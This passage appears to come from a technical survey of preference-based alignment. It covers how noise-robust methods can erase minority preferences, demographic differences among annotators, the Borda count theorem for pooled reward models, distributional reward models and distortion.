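The average scores show the weakness more clearly. PEBBLE scored lower with feature-dependent flips than with uniform ones in 57% of the comparisons described earlier, and RIME did in 69%. In the worst case, on HalfCheetah with 40% of labels flipped on similar clips with close scores, RIME scored almost zero, while PEBBLE averaged 280. RIME had scored 309 with uniform flips at the same rate.

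A method with no filter can also make errors worse. SURF, which uses its reward model to label additional clips, often performed worst of the four on HalfCheetah. Li and colleagues suggest that SURF spreads the original mistakes to the new labels. RUNE tended to be the most stable.

### Why minority preferences can disappear

Suppose nine in ten annotators firmly prefer A, the tenth firmly prefers B, and every label matches its annotator's preference. Each label for B still contradicts the policy's gap of 2.20 in favor of A, just as a mistaken label from someone who prefers A would.

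If the method discards half the labels for B, the remaining split is 90 to 5, and the fitted gap rises to 2.89. At β = 0.5, with a reference policy that gives both responses equal probability, the tuned policy's odds in favour of A rise from 81 to 1 to 324 to 1. If the method reverses those labels instead, the split becomes 95 to 5 and the odds rise to 361 to 1. The fitted model now gives the remaining labels for B a lower probability, so the next round may remove more of them.

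Methods that use one rule for all labels can have the same effect. With an assumed flip rate of 5%, the debiased loss reduces the minority's 10% share to (0.10 − 0.05)/0.90, or about 5.6%. At an assumed 10%, it treats the whole minority as noise. The sigmoid loss widens any majority's lead, even when every label is correct.

PLC-DPO's tied state offers limited protection. It suits pairs on which people are evenly divided or indifferent, but if one person in ten firmly disagrees with the rest, that person's label is more likely to be assigned to the flipped state. On the human judgements in MultiPref, the average tied weight was 0.081 when annotators agreed and 0.090 when they diverged, so the policy's gaps were a poor guide to whether people disagreed.

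The experiments on language models would not have shown such a loss. Nishimori et al., Luo et al., Cho et al. and Qu et al. all scored the final policies with judge models that apply one standard to everyone. If a method removed a minority's preferences and the judge's standard matched the majority's preferences, the win rate would go up.

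## Do annotators from different backgrounds produce different policies?

Policies tuned on ratings from different demographic groups behave differently, but the main experiment on this question found differences of only a few percentage points. The groups' average ratings also differ, though much less than individual ratings differ within each group. Studies of real people provide much more evidence about their ratings and choices than about the resulting policies.

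### Group differences in ratings

For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person read five responses from a pool of 1,761 prompt-response pairs and rated, on a five-point scale, how much they agreed that each response was toxic, emotionally aware, sensitive, stereotypically biased and helpful. This produced 5,475 ratings on each of the five dimensions, or about three per response.

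All the prompts concerned gender, and some came from collections meant to provoke harmful answers. An uncensored 7-billion-parameter model wrote the responses. To vary the responses, the researchers sometimes told the model to answer as, for example, an empathetic person or someone who believes in patriarchy.

Raters disagreed in 85.3% of cases. This figure counts any difference, even between "agree" and "strongly agree", so it is not comparable with the rates at which annotators choose opposite responses. Three people picking at random from the five answers would differ 96% of the time.

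The researchers then estimated how each rating depended on the rater's country, gender, age, politics and ethnicity. The next table shows the clear effects. An odds ratio of 0.82 means that men's odds of calling a response toxic were 18% lower than women's, not that their ratings were 18% lower. The last column shows each effect when the comparison group has a 50% chance of giving a response the label in question, such as "toxic".

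| Raters | Compared with | Description | Odds ratio | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | Toxic | 0.82 | 45% |
| Men | Women | Stereotypically biased | 0.79 | 44% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Emotionally aware | 1.27 | 56% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Sensitive | 1.28 | 56% |
| Black raters | White raters | Emotionally aware | 1.44 | 59% |
| Black raters | White raters | Sensitive | 1.58 | 61% |
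| Aged 51–60 | Aged 18–30 | Helpful | 0.59 | 37% |

These are seven of the 70 effects the researchers tested. All seven have p-values of about 0.01 or less, and chance alone would produce fewer than one such result on average in 70 tests, so most of them are probably real. The other 63 showed no clear difference. Country had no significant effect on any dimension, and politics and ethnicity had none on toxicity.

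### Agreement within groups

Ali and colleagues also measured how far members of the same group agreed about toxicity, using Krippendorff's α:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's α is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would if their ratings were shuffled among the responses. Within groups, α was 0.33 for conservatives, 0.35 for White raters, 0.38 for both men and women, 0.39 for liberals and 0.44 for Black raters. Men therefore disagreed with other men about 62% as much as they would have by chance. If gender, politics or ethnicity determined what people found toxic, α within each group would be close to 1.

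The odds ratios also imply that the groups' judgements overlap heavily. When a man and a woman of the same age, politics, ethnicity and country rate the same response, the woman's underlying judgement is harsher at most 53% of the time under the fitted model, compared with 50% if gender made no difference. For the larger gap between Black and White raters on emotional awareness, the figure is 56%.

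People in the same demographic group do not all have the same preferences. But each participant rated each response only once, so α cannot distinguish lasting differences in taste from inconsistent or careless rating.

### Policies tuned on each group's ratings

To see whether these differences carry over to a policy, Ali and colleagues tuned separate models on ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants. Both groups in each comparison gave the same number of ratings. They converted the ratings into pairs, labeled the better-rated response "chosen", and trained with DPO. They did this for seven uncensored open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

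Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, gave each response a toxicity score from 0 to 1 and a yes-or-no rating for emotional awareness. In a check on 50 responses, its scores agreed with those of two human experts 85% of the time.

Models tuned on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those tuned on conservatives', and models tuned on White participants' ratings scored 4.7 points higher than those tuned on Black participants'. Models tuned on women's ratings scored 3.4 points lower on toxicity than those tuned on men's. Tuning on one group's toxicity ratings did not significantly change emotional awareness, and tuning on one group's emotional awareness ratings did not significantly change toxicity.

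Conservative and Black raters had given higher ratings for emotional awareness, yet the models tuned on their ratings scored lower on it. This can happen because DPO learns only which of two responses is better. If one group rates every response a point higher than another group does, both produce the same pairs and the same policy. The policy depends on how a group orders the responses, which its average rating does not show.

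A lower score also doesn't mean that a model works badly for its group, because Conservative or Black raters may value forms of emotional awareness that GPT-4o-mini does not recognise. Testing this would require members of each group to compare the model tuned on their own group's ratings with the other model, which the experiment did not do.

The differences could also depend on which people happened to take part. All seven models learned from the same ratings, so their agreement shows that the effect is not limited to one model, but it doesn't show that new raters would produce the effect again. The 138 Black participants supplied about 690 ratings of emotional awareness, and the matching White sample was no larger. Tuning models on two random samples of White raters would show how big a difference chance alone can produce.

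Converting ratings into pairs probably also added wrong labels. Each person saw only five of the 1,761 responses, so different people had usually rated the two responses in a pair. If a strict person rated the better response and a lenient person rated the worse one, the worse response could get the higher rating even though both people would have preferred the better one.

### Keeping every rating or taking a majority vote

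Ali and colleagues found that how they combined ratings had a larger effect than whose ratings they used. They tuned models on toxicity ratings combined in five ways and measured how far the toxicity score fell compared with the untuned models.

| Treatment of the ratings | Fall in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings of each response | 0.229 |
| Take the majority vote | 0.158 |
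| Keep one rating at random | 0.146 |
| Keep only responses on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. This difference of 0.084 is about two and a half times the difference between the model tuned on women's ratings and the one tuned on men's.

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal. Part of the advantage of keeping every rating may come from having more data, since this leaves 5,475 ratings, while a majority vote leaves one label for each of 1,761 responses. Only about 250 responses were unanimous, and using only those gave the weakest result.

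Averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating, even though it leaves one label per response, like majority voting, so more data cannot be the whole explanation. Averaging also doesn't preserve disagreement, because it replaces several opinions with a compromise. It more likely did well because it uses information that a majority vote discards. If three people rate a response 1, 2 and 5, there is no majority, and the researchers broke such ties at random. The average rounds to 3, which reflects all three ratings. With about three raters and five possible answers, such ties may be common, which would explain why majority voting did little better than picking one rating at random.

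The number of points on the scale had a similar effect. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with five-point ratings, but by only 0.198 when the ratings were reduced to yes or no. Both results support keeping all the information in the ratings. They don't show that the policy represents minority views better, because the experiment scored every model on one standard, lower toxicity.

In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) argue for preserving disagreement because the variety of human judgements is valuable in itself, whether or not it improves a model's scores. They ask developers to release each annotator's labels instead of a single combined label.

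### Preferences across countries

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) covers many more countries. Its 1,500 participants were born in 75 countries and held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. They chose their own topics and rated up to four competing responses to the first message in each conversation.

The models' rankings varied with the participants' region. Llama 7B ranked seven places lower among participants from Asia than it did overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among those from Africa. But rankings based on 100 randomly chosen participants also varied widely, so some of the regional shifts may be due to chance. Some models also did better in conversations about controversial subjects than in ordinary ones. Participants preferred different answers even when they asked nearly the same question, as when seven religious and seven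 non-religious participants asked whether God exists.

Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting a sample of participants pick one model for everyone. US participants as a whole tended to like the chosen model less when 100 men picked it than when 100 people from the full US sample did. When 100 White participants picked, the full US sample liked the model slightly more on average, but non-White participants liked it less. No model was the favourite of more than 45% of the US participants who saw it alongside three others. The simulated choices were between finished models, so they show that who chooses matters, but not how much tuning on each group's ratings would change a policy.

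A larger survey found little difference between countries. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) surveyed 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as for travel tips or help with writing, and chose between four responses to each. Three responses expressed different values, and the fourth was a language model's default answer.

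Most of the requests tested one of two value dimensions. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular and rational ones. The second runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress autonomy and diversity. In the World Values Survey, a long-running international study, these dimensions explain much of the difference between countries. In the chatbot survey, however, people within each country varied widely, but the five countries' distributions looked much alike. Zhang, Milli and colleagues suspect that everyday requests do not bring out the divisions that questions about God or abortion do.

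The countries did differ in how often people chose the default answer, from 61% of the time in the United States to 35% in India. The main analysis left those choices out, so a typical American's score on each value dimension rests on only about three choices. People who picked at random from the remaining responses would also tend to score near the middle, but their scores would vary widely. Part of the variation within countries may therefore reflect indecision rather than lasting differences in values.

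*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study, provides similar evidence of variation within one country. Twenty Malaysians marked responses as acceptable or not, with three people judging the responses to each of 107 prompts. For 79% of the prompts, a majority accepted more than one response, so picking a single winner would discard an answer that most judges accepted. For example, the date of independence could be 1957, for Malaya, or 1963, for the larger federation of Malaysia.

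But participants accepted 65% of all responses. If each person had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of the prompts would still have had more than one majority-approved answer. The observed 79% therefore reflects that people found most of the responses acceptable, and is not evidence that their judgements followed cultural lines.

### Do the responses on offer reveal the differences?

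Annotators can express a preference only if the responses they compare differ in a way they care about. Zhang, Milli and colleagues gave the survey's requests to 21 language models and found that nearly all the English answers leaned towards secular and self-expression values. The range of these answers matched only 41% of the participants' preferences. On average, four responses sampled from the same model included at least one traditional response 15% of the time and at least one expressing survival values 30% of the time. Asking a model to write four responses at once that represented diverse values raised these figures to 60% and 53%.

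The researchers then tested how this affects tuning. They took prompts from PRISM and had GPT-4o label the responses as if it were an annotator who always favoured one value. They tuned models on these labels and used the same judge to compare each tuned model with the original. The next table gives win rates for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model tuned with DPO, where 50% means no change.

| Value favoured by the labels | Responses sampled from one model | Responses sampled from 21 models | Deliberately varied responses |
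|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

With ordinary responses, labels that always favoured traditional values barely changed the policy. Adding more models helped less than asking one model for varied responses. Two groups with opposite values could therefore produce nearly identical policies because the responses they compared were too similar. Ali and colleagues generated their responses from deliberately contrasting instructions, so ordinary datasets might show even smaller differences between groups.

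The same project released Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons between deliberately varied responses. The comparisons come from 3,603 annotators in the five countries, and at least ten people judged responses to each of 2,582 prompts, which allows comparison of variation within and between groups on the same responses. But the tuning experiments used GPT-4o's labels rather than these human ones, so they do not show whether annotators in Brazil and France would produce different policies.

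### How well does background predict preferences?

Background gives some information about what people prefer, but not much about any one person. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports that, in general surveys, political views explain about 10% of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles and about 1.5% in their confidence in banks. Even on a subject as political as gender roles, about 90% of the variation is therefore among people with similar politics. These surveys measured attitudes rather than choices between a model's responses, but the results are consistent with the low agreement that Ali and colleagues found within groups.

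Small average differences between groups can still matter, because tuning can amplify a slight preference in the data. If most annotators come from one group, the whole dataset leans toward that group's preferences.

This is a reason to recruit annotators from varied backgrounds, even though no group is uniform. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of the field, recommends using demographic labels to define a population and check how well a model represents it, not to assume that each group has one viewpoint. Dividing people into smaller subgroups makes each subgroup's average less certain, because it is based on fewer people.

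Language models are a poor substitute for the missing annotators. *When Synthetic Users Fail* reports that when models answered survey questions as people with given backgrounds, political views appeared to explain 60–69% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles, compared with 10% among real people. A policy tuned on such simulated answers would learn much larger differences between groups than actually exist.

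## What does one reward learned from a mixed population represent?

When people with different preferences supply the comparisons, a standard reward model ranks responses by how often each one beats a random alternative from the data. This average win rate is called the Borda count, and it is also the basis of a voting rule. It often gives the same order as people's average reward, but the two can differ when some people care much more than others. The Borda count also depends on which responses are in the data.

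### Why pooled choices do not fit one reward

Suppose everyone follows a Bradley-Terry model, but half the population has rewards of 2.20, 0 and 0 for responses A, B and C, and the other half has rewards of 0, 0 and −2.20.

| Choice | First half | Second half | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| B over C | 50% | 90% | 70% |
| A over C | 90% | 90% | 90% |

In a Bradley-Terry model, reward differences add, so odds multiply. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, each at odds of 7 to 3, then A should beat C at odds of 49 to 9, or 84% of the time. The pooled rate for A over C is 90%, so no three rewards reproduce all three rates. Shirali and colleagues base their proof about such mixtures on a similar argument.

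For a single pair, one reward gap can always match the pooled rate, but it usually differs from the population's average gap. Between A and B, the two halves have gaps of 2.20 and 0, which average 1.10. The pooled rate of 70% gives a fitted gap of 0.85. The fitted gap is smaller because the sigmoid function flattens out at large gaps, so a very strong preference moves the pooled rate little more than a fairly strong one.

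### The Borda count theorem

For a given prompt, let D be the distribution from which the responses in the data come. The Borda count of a response y is

Borda(y) = average, over alternatives z from D, of P(y chosen over z)

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a reward fitted to a mixed population ranks responses by their Borda counts, where a response compared with itself counts as a tie, or one half. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), traces the main equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who came before Bradley and Terry, and gives a short proof.

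With unlimited data, the slope of the loss with respect to the reward of y is proportional to

average over z of [ σ( r(y) − r(z) ) − P(y chosen over z) ]

At the minimum this slope is zero, so

Borda(y) = average over z of σ( r(y) − r(z) )

The right-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count.

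The fitted model matches each response's average win rate, even where it gets individual pairs wrong. In the example with A, B and C, if all three are equally common in the data, the model predicts rates of about 72.5%, 72.5% and 87.5% instead of 70%, 70% and 90%. A's average win rate against B and C is 80% in both cases.

The proof also applies to DPO, which replaces the reward with β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). Shirali and colleagues show that ranking responses by π(y)/π_ref(y) then gives the same order as ranking them by Borda count. The exact solution to the RLHF objective has this property too, because it multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows with the reward. The ratio measures change relative to the reference policy, so a response with the highest Borda count can still be rare after tuning if the reference policy almost never produces it.

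### What the theorem assumes

The fitted reward can rank responses differently from their raw win rates unless both responses in a pair are drawn independently from the same distribution. If good responses are mostly compared with other good responses, for example, their win rates understate their quality, whereas the fitted reward accounts for the quality of the responses they were compared with.

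The best-fitting rewards must also be finite. A response that wins every comparison would get an infinite reward, so Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large rewards. They prove that the result still holds with this penalty when all pairs are equally likely to be compared.

The hardest condition to meet is that the model can set each response's reward independently of the others. Real reward models use one network for all prompts and responses, so changing one reward changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward that is a weighted sum of fixed features can rank a response below one that every annotator considers worse. The Borda count never does this, because if everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response also wins at least as often against every third response. Real datasets also contain only a few of the possible pairs for each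 prompt, so the network has to estimate the missing win rates from similar cases.

### Hidden context and the student-aid example

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a choice but is not an input to the reward model. It includes the annotator's identity, the criterion they applied and any random error in their judgement. The theorem therefore covers both wrong labels and real differences in preference.

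As with single pairs, flipping labels at a uniform rate below 50% doesn't change the order of the Borda counts, but flipping them at a rate that depends on features can. When labels differ because people want different things, every label can be correct, and the open question is whether the Borda count is a good way to combine their preferences.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chatbot that helps students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income US students pay for college. Most customers come from high-income families and prefer other content, so tuning makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This helps the majority slightly but seriously harms students who need the money.

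Suppose 80% of customers have high incomes and lose 1 unit of reward when they see the grant information, while the other 20% gain 10. Showing the information is better on average, because the mean effect is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = +1.2. But if everyone always picks what they prefer, showing it is chosen in only 20% of comparisons, so its fitted reward is ln 4, or 1.39, lower than that of not showing it. With β = 0.5 and a reference policy that gives both options equal probability, a policy tuned on the fitted reward has odds of 16 to 1 against showing the information, whereas one tuned on the average reward would have odds of 11 to 1 in favour.

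If people always choose the response they value more, a response's Borda count is the average, over the population, of the share of alternatives each person values less than that response, counting ties as half. If a low-income student ranks the grant information first, that ranking counts the same whether the information is worth 10 units or 1,000 to the student.

This limit on strong preferences can also be useful. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that serving whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

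### When the Borda count matches average reward

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the two orders agree if people's deviations from each response's average reward are independent draws from one distribution shared by all responses, and if small differences between two deviations are possible. Under these conditions, if A has a higher average reward than B, A beats B more than half the time and beats any third response at least as often as B does.

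Momentary errors of judgement may satisfy this condition, but lasting tastes usually don't. Someone who likes one long answer probably likes other long answers, so their deviations are not independent. Some responses also divide people more than others, as the grant information does.

Siththaranjan and colleagues simulated the effect of divisive responses. They numbered responses from 0 to 1, and everyone valued each response below 0.8 at its number. Half the population valued each response from 0.8 upwards at twice its number, and the other half valued it at zero. Response 0.9 therefore has an average reward of 0.9 but a Borda count of only 0.5, the same as response 0.4. The fitted rewards closely followed the Borda count.

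The learned reward can rank options differently from the average reward even when the majority agrees with the average on every pair. In another example from the same work, 60% of people value A at 10 and the rest value it at 0; 90% value B at 3 and the rest value it at 1; and everyone values C at 2. The average rewards are 6 for A, 2.8 for B and 2 for C. A beats each of the others in 60% of comparisons, and B beats C in 90%. If all three are equally common in the data, B has a Borda count of 0.60 and A has 0.57, so the reward model ranks B first.

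No method of fitting anonymous comparisons can always identify which option has the higher average value. Suppose half of a population values B 3 units more than A and the other half values it 1 unit less, so B is better by 1 on average. In a second population, half values B 1 unit more than A and the other half values it 3 units less, so B is worse by 1 on average. If everyone picks what they prefer, both populations split 50 to 50, and any method that uses only those choices must treat them alike.

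### When a compromise wins

Shirali and colleagues give an example about the length of summaries. The population has three equally common types of people, with these rewards:

| Type of person | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly prefers long | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Strongly prefers short | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward but the highest Borda count. Against a short summary, two types prefer medium by 1 unit and each chooses it 73% of the time. The third type prefers short by 3 units and chooses medium 5% of the time. On average, medium is chosen (73% + 73% + 5%)/3, or about 50.3%, of the time. The average is the same against a long summary. Short and long are each chosen half the time when compared with each other, so medium ranks first by Borda count.

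Medium summaries lead by only 0.013 in fitted reward. If the reference policy writes each length a third of the time and β = 0.5, tuning on the fitted reward would raise the share of medium summaries to 33.9%, while tuning on the average reward would lower it to 20.4%. So at this value of β, the main fault is that the policy barely responds to the strong preferences for short and long summaries. As β approaches zero, the share of medium summaries approaches 100%.

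Taking a majority vote on each comparison before training would greatly exaggerate medium's lead. With a large enough panel, its 50.3% would become a win in every recorded comparison. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers take such votes, and that the reward model then ranks responses by how many rivals they beat in a majority vote.

The result also depends on the choice sharpness κ, which is how reliably people pick what they value more. Medium wins 47.6% of its comparisons and ranks last if κ falls from 1 to 0.5, but wins 58.8% if κ rises to 2. The three types' rewards, and therefore the averages, are the same in each case.

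A medium summary may still be a reasonable choice for a policy that has to serve everyone, because it gives each type a reward of 1, whereas a short or long summary gives one type 4 and the other two 0. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count tends to favour widely acceptable responses over divisive ones. Critics object that this tendency rewards bland responses.

### How the available responses change the ranking

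A response's average reward depends only on the response and the people. Its Borda count also depends on the alternatives in the data, which come from the developer's model and sampling method. Shirali and colleagues show how sensitive the Borda ranking can be to these alternatives, using two equally common types of people and three responses, X, Y and Z.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for type 1 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
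| Reward for type 2 | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average reward | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Y beats X in 50.2% of comparisons. Against Z, X wins 57.5% and Y wins only 52.0%, so adding more of Z to the data raises X's Borda count relative to Y's. When Z makes up 2% of the responses and X and Y share the rest equally, Y has the highest Borda count. When Z makes up 4%, X does. The top response changes when Z's share is about 3.7%, and collecting more comparisons from the same distribution would not undo the change.

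Near the switch, at 4%, X's Borda count is 50.20% and Y's is 50.18%, so a policy would treat them almost alike at ordinary values of β. But when all three responses are equally common, X leads 52.4% to 50.7%, although Y still has the higher average reward.

Something similar can happen when a language model generates the responses. If it writes many versions of one answer and only a few of another, the repeated answer has more influence on every other response's Borda count. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that weights each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closest to it, so that near-copies share their weight. The developer still has to choose a similarity measure, and different measures can produce different rankings.

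Shirali and colleagues also tested the Borda count on Pew Research Center surveys. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The researchers divided respondents into Republicans (45%), Democrats (48%) and people with neither leaning or no answer (7%), and estimated each group's rewards from how often it gave each answer.

When all answers were equally likely to be sampled as alternatives, "not too likely" had the highest Borda count, although each group ranked it second or third. "Not at all likely", the first choice of Republicans and the second choice of the smallest group, had the highest average reward. Moving 20% of the sampling probability from some answers to others changed which answer had the highest Borda count.

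The researchers selected this example. Across 1,519 questions from 19 surveys, changing how often each alternative appeared could alter the Borda ranking in 306 cases (20%) and the top answer in 136 (9%). In half of those 306 cases, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough to change the ranking. In most cases the Borda count and average reward gave the same ranking, possibly because the political groups often answered alike.

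The surveys probably understate how much people differ, because the method assumes that everyone in a political group has the same rewards. The surveys are also an indirect test of preference tuning, because an answer about buying a car describes the respondent, while annotators judge responses that a policy might give to someone else.

### Fitting a spread of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, which gives each response a range of possible rewards instead of a single number. The range is meant to show how much the reward varies with hidden context. In one version, the model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response, and treats the rewards of two responses as independent draws from normal distributions. The probability of choosing A over B is then

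P(A chosen over B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Training finds the means and spreads that make the recorded choices most probable. Another version assigns probabilities to ten fixed reward levels.

To measure how much hidden context affects a dataset, the researchers calculated the explained variance:

r² = variance of μ / (variance of μ + average of s²)

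A value near 1 means that the text of the responses accounts for nearly all the variation in reward, and a lower value means that more of the variation comes from factors missing from the model's input.

They tested this in 2023 with Llama-2-7B, a small language model, and Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Annotators had judged part of the data by helpfulness and part by harmlessness. The version with means and spreads had an explained variance of 0.89 on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels and 0.53 on both together. The version with ten levels had 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. In both versions, explained variance was clearly lower on the combined labels, although the model was given no information that there were two criteria.

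In the original dataset, harmful requests mostly came with harmlessness labels and ordinary requests with helpfulness labels, so a model could infer the criterion from the prompt. To make the criterion harder to guess, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. The experiment shows that the method can detect a strong conflict unrelated to the prompt, but real disagreements may be weaker or easier to predict.

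A low explained variance also doesn't show why labels conflict, because careless annotation and real differences in preference can both lead to larger spreads.

### Choosing by the low end of the spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues then used the spread to rank responses more cautiously. They ranked each response by the 1% quantile of its reward, the level that the reward falls below only 1% of the time, instead of by the mean. With a normal distribution this is μ − 2.33s, so a response with a large spread needs a much higher mean to rank above one with a small spread.

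They tested this on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. One response in each pair was safe and the other harmful. The next table shows how often each reward model preferred the harmful response, and how often it picked the more helpful response in ordinary conversations.

| Reward model | Training labels | Preferred harmful response | Picked more helpful response |
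|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, ranked by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, ranked by low end | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten levels, ranked by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten levels, ranked by low end | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Harmful responses often scored well on helpfulness and badly on harmlessness, which gave them a large spread of scores. Ranking by the low end of the spread therefore pushed them down, but it also lowered helpfulness accuracy by about two points compared with the standard model. The version with ten levels ranked the harmful response higher in about 25 of the 187 pairs, compared with 47 for the standard model. The researchers tested only how the reward models ranked existing responses and did not tune a policy on the low-end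 rewards.

This caution makes sense when one of the conflicting criteria is safety. In the student-aid example, it could make things worse. People disagree about the grant information, so its scores would have a large spread, and ranking by the low end would penalise it further, even though the people who want it need it badly.

### Can comparisons identify the spread?

Work in 2025 and 2026 has questioned whether comparisons contain enough information to estimate these spreads. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that adding a constant to every mean doesn't change any predicted choice, and neither does multiplying all means and spreads by the same positive number. The absolute size of a spread therefore has no meaning.

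The same is true if the constants differ between prompts, because people compare only responses to the same prompt. The labels alone therefore do not determine the explained variance, r². Suppose that the means have a variance of 1 and every spread is 1, so r² is 0.5. Adding 3 to every mean on a random half of the prompts and subtracting 3 on the other half raises r² to 0.91 without changing any prediction. Comparing r² between models trained in the same way may still be informative, as in the test on HH-RLHF.

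Shifting or rescaling all the rewards for a prompt does not change which response has the highest 1% quantile. But comparisons of a single pair cannot determine which response's reward has the larger spread. Suppose people choose A over B 69% of the time. Mean rewards of 0.5 for A and 0 for B fit this rate equally well whether A has a spread of 1 and B has none, or B has a spread of 1 and A has none. B has the higher 1% quantile in the first case, and A does in the second.

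More responses to the same prompt can help determine the means and spreads. With n responses, there are n(n − 1)/2 win rates and, after fixing the constant and the scale, 2n − 2 unknown means and spreads. At least four responses are therefore necessary, even if rewards are independent. With fewer, the estimated spreads depend on what the network has learned from other prompts.

Independence is a doubtful assumption, since the same person judges both responses. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) allows a person's rewards for different responses to be correlated. It proves that pairwise comparisons cannot then recover the means and correlations, but that asking people to pick the best of three responses can. These choices add information about how people rank all three. For example, the probability that a person ranks them A, B, C equals the probability that they prefer B to C minus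 the probability that they pick B as the best of the three.

Fang and colleagues keep pairwise comparisons but add two yes-or-no labels for each response, showing whether its quality is above a low bar and above a high bar. Suppose the bars are at rewards of 0 and 1. If a response clears the low bar 84% of the time and the high bar 50% of the time, its mean reward is 1 and its spread is 1. If it clears the low bar 98% of the time instead, its mean is still 1 but its spread is only about 0.5. Fang and colleagues prove that two such bars are enough to identify the mean and the spread under the normal model.

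The tests used datasets with several judgements per pair. One 3-billion-parameter model predicted means and spreads without the extra labels. After training on MultiPref, it picked the better response 73.2% of the time on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 71.7% for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model and 78.4% to 82.1% for versions with the extra labels. On HelpSteer3, the scores in the same order were 78.7%, 79.4% and 79.9% to 83.8%. Learning a spread from comparisons alone therefore made little difference to accuracy.

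Ranking by a low quantile helped again when the model with extra labels was used to choose the best of several responses. The lower the quantile, the better the chosen responses scored with a separate reward model used as the judge. As in the tests of robust training methods, though, the judge applied one standard to everyone.

The extra labels came from other reward models or from a language model acting as a judge, and the models without them lacked that information. Some of the improvement in accuracy may therefore come from learning what a stronger model rates highly. If each response has one label from one judge, the spread partly reflects how hard that judge's scores are to predict, so it may differ from the spread of opinion among people.

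## How far does one policy fall short of what the population wants on average?

A policy tuned on pooled comparisons can leave people much worse off, on average, than the best single policy would. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss with a ratio:

distortion = average utility of the best available policy / average utility of the tuned policy

Utility is a person's own reward for a response, on a scale from 0 to 1. Distortion is the average utility people could have had divided by the average utility they get. A distortion of 1 means nothing is lost, and a distortion of 2 means people get half of what they could have had. A training method's distortion is the highest ratio any population could produce, even with unlimited comparisons.

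Because utilities cannot exceed 1, the choice sharpness κ must now represent how reliable people's choices are. Someone whose utilities for two responses differ by 1, the maximum, picks the better one with probability σ(κ). At κ = 4.6, that person picks the worse one 1% of the time.

### How wavering reveals strength of preference

Suppose 60% of people value A 0.2 more than B, and 40% value B 1.0 more than A. Then B is better on average by 0.4 × 1.0 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.28.

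| κ | People who prefer A choose it | People who prefer B choose it | A's share of all choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73% | 99% | 44% |
| 20 | 98% | almost 100% | 59% |

At κ = 5, a policy that follows the pooled choices rightly favours B. People who mildly prefer A often choose B by mistake, while people who strongly prefer B rarely choose A, so B gains more votes than it loses. At κ = 20, both groups rarely make such mistakes, so the pooled choices mostly reflect how many people prefer each option, and the policy wrongly favours A. The policy switches from B to A at a κ of about 8. Random errors in individual choices therefore provide information about how strongly people care.

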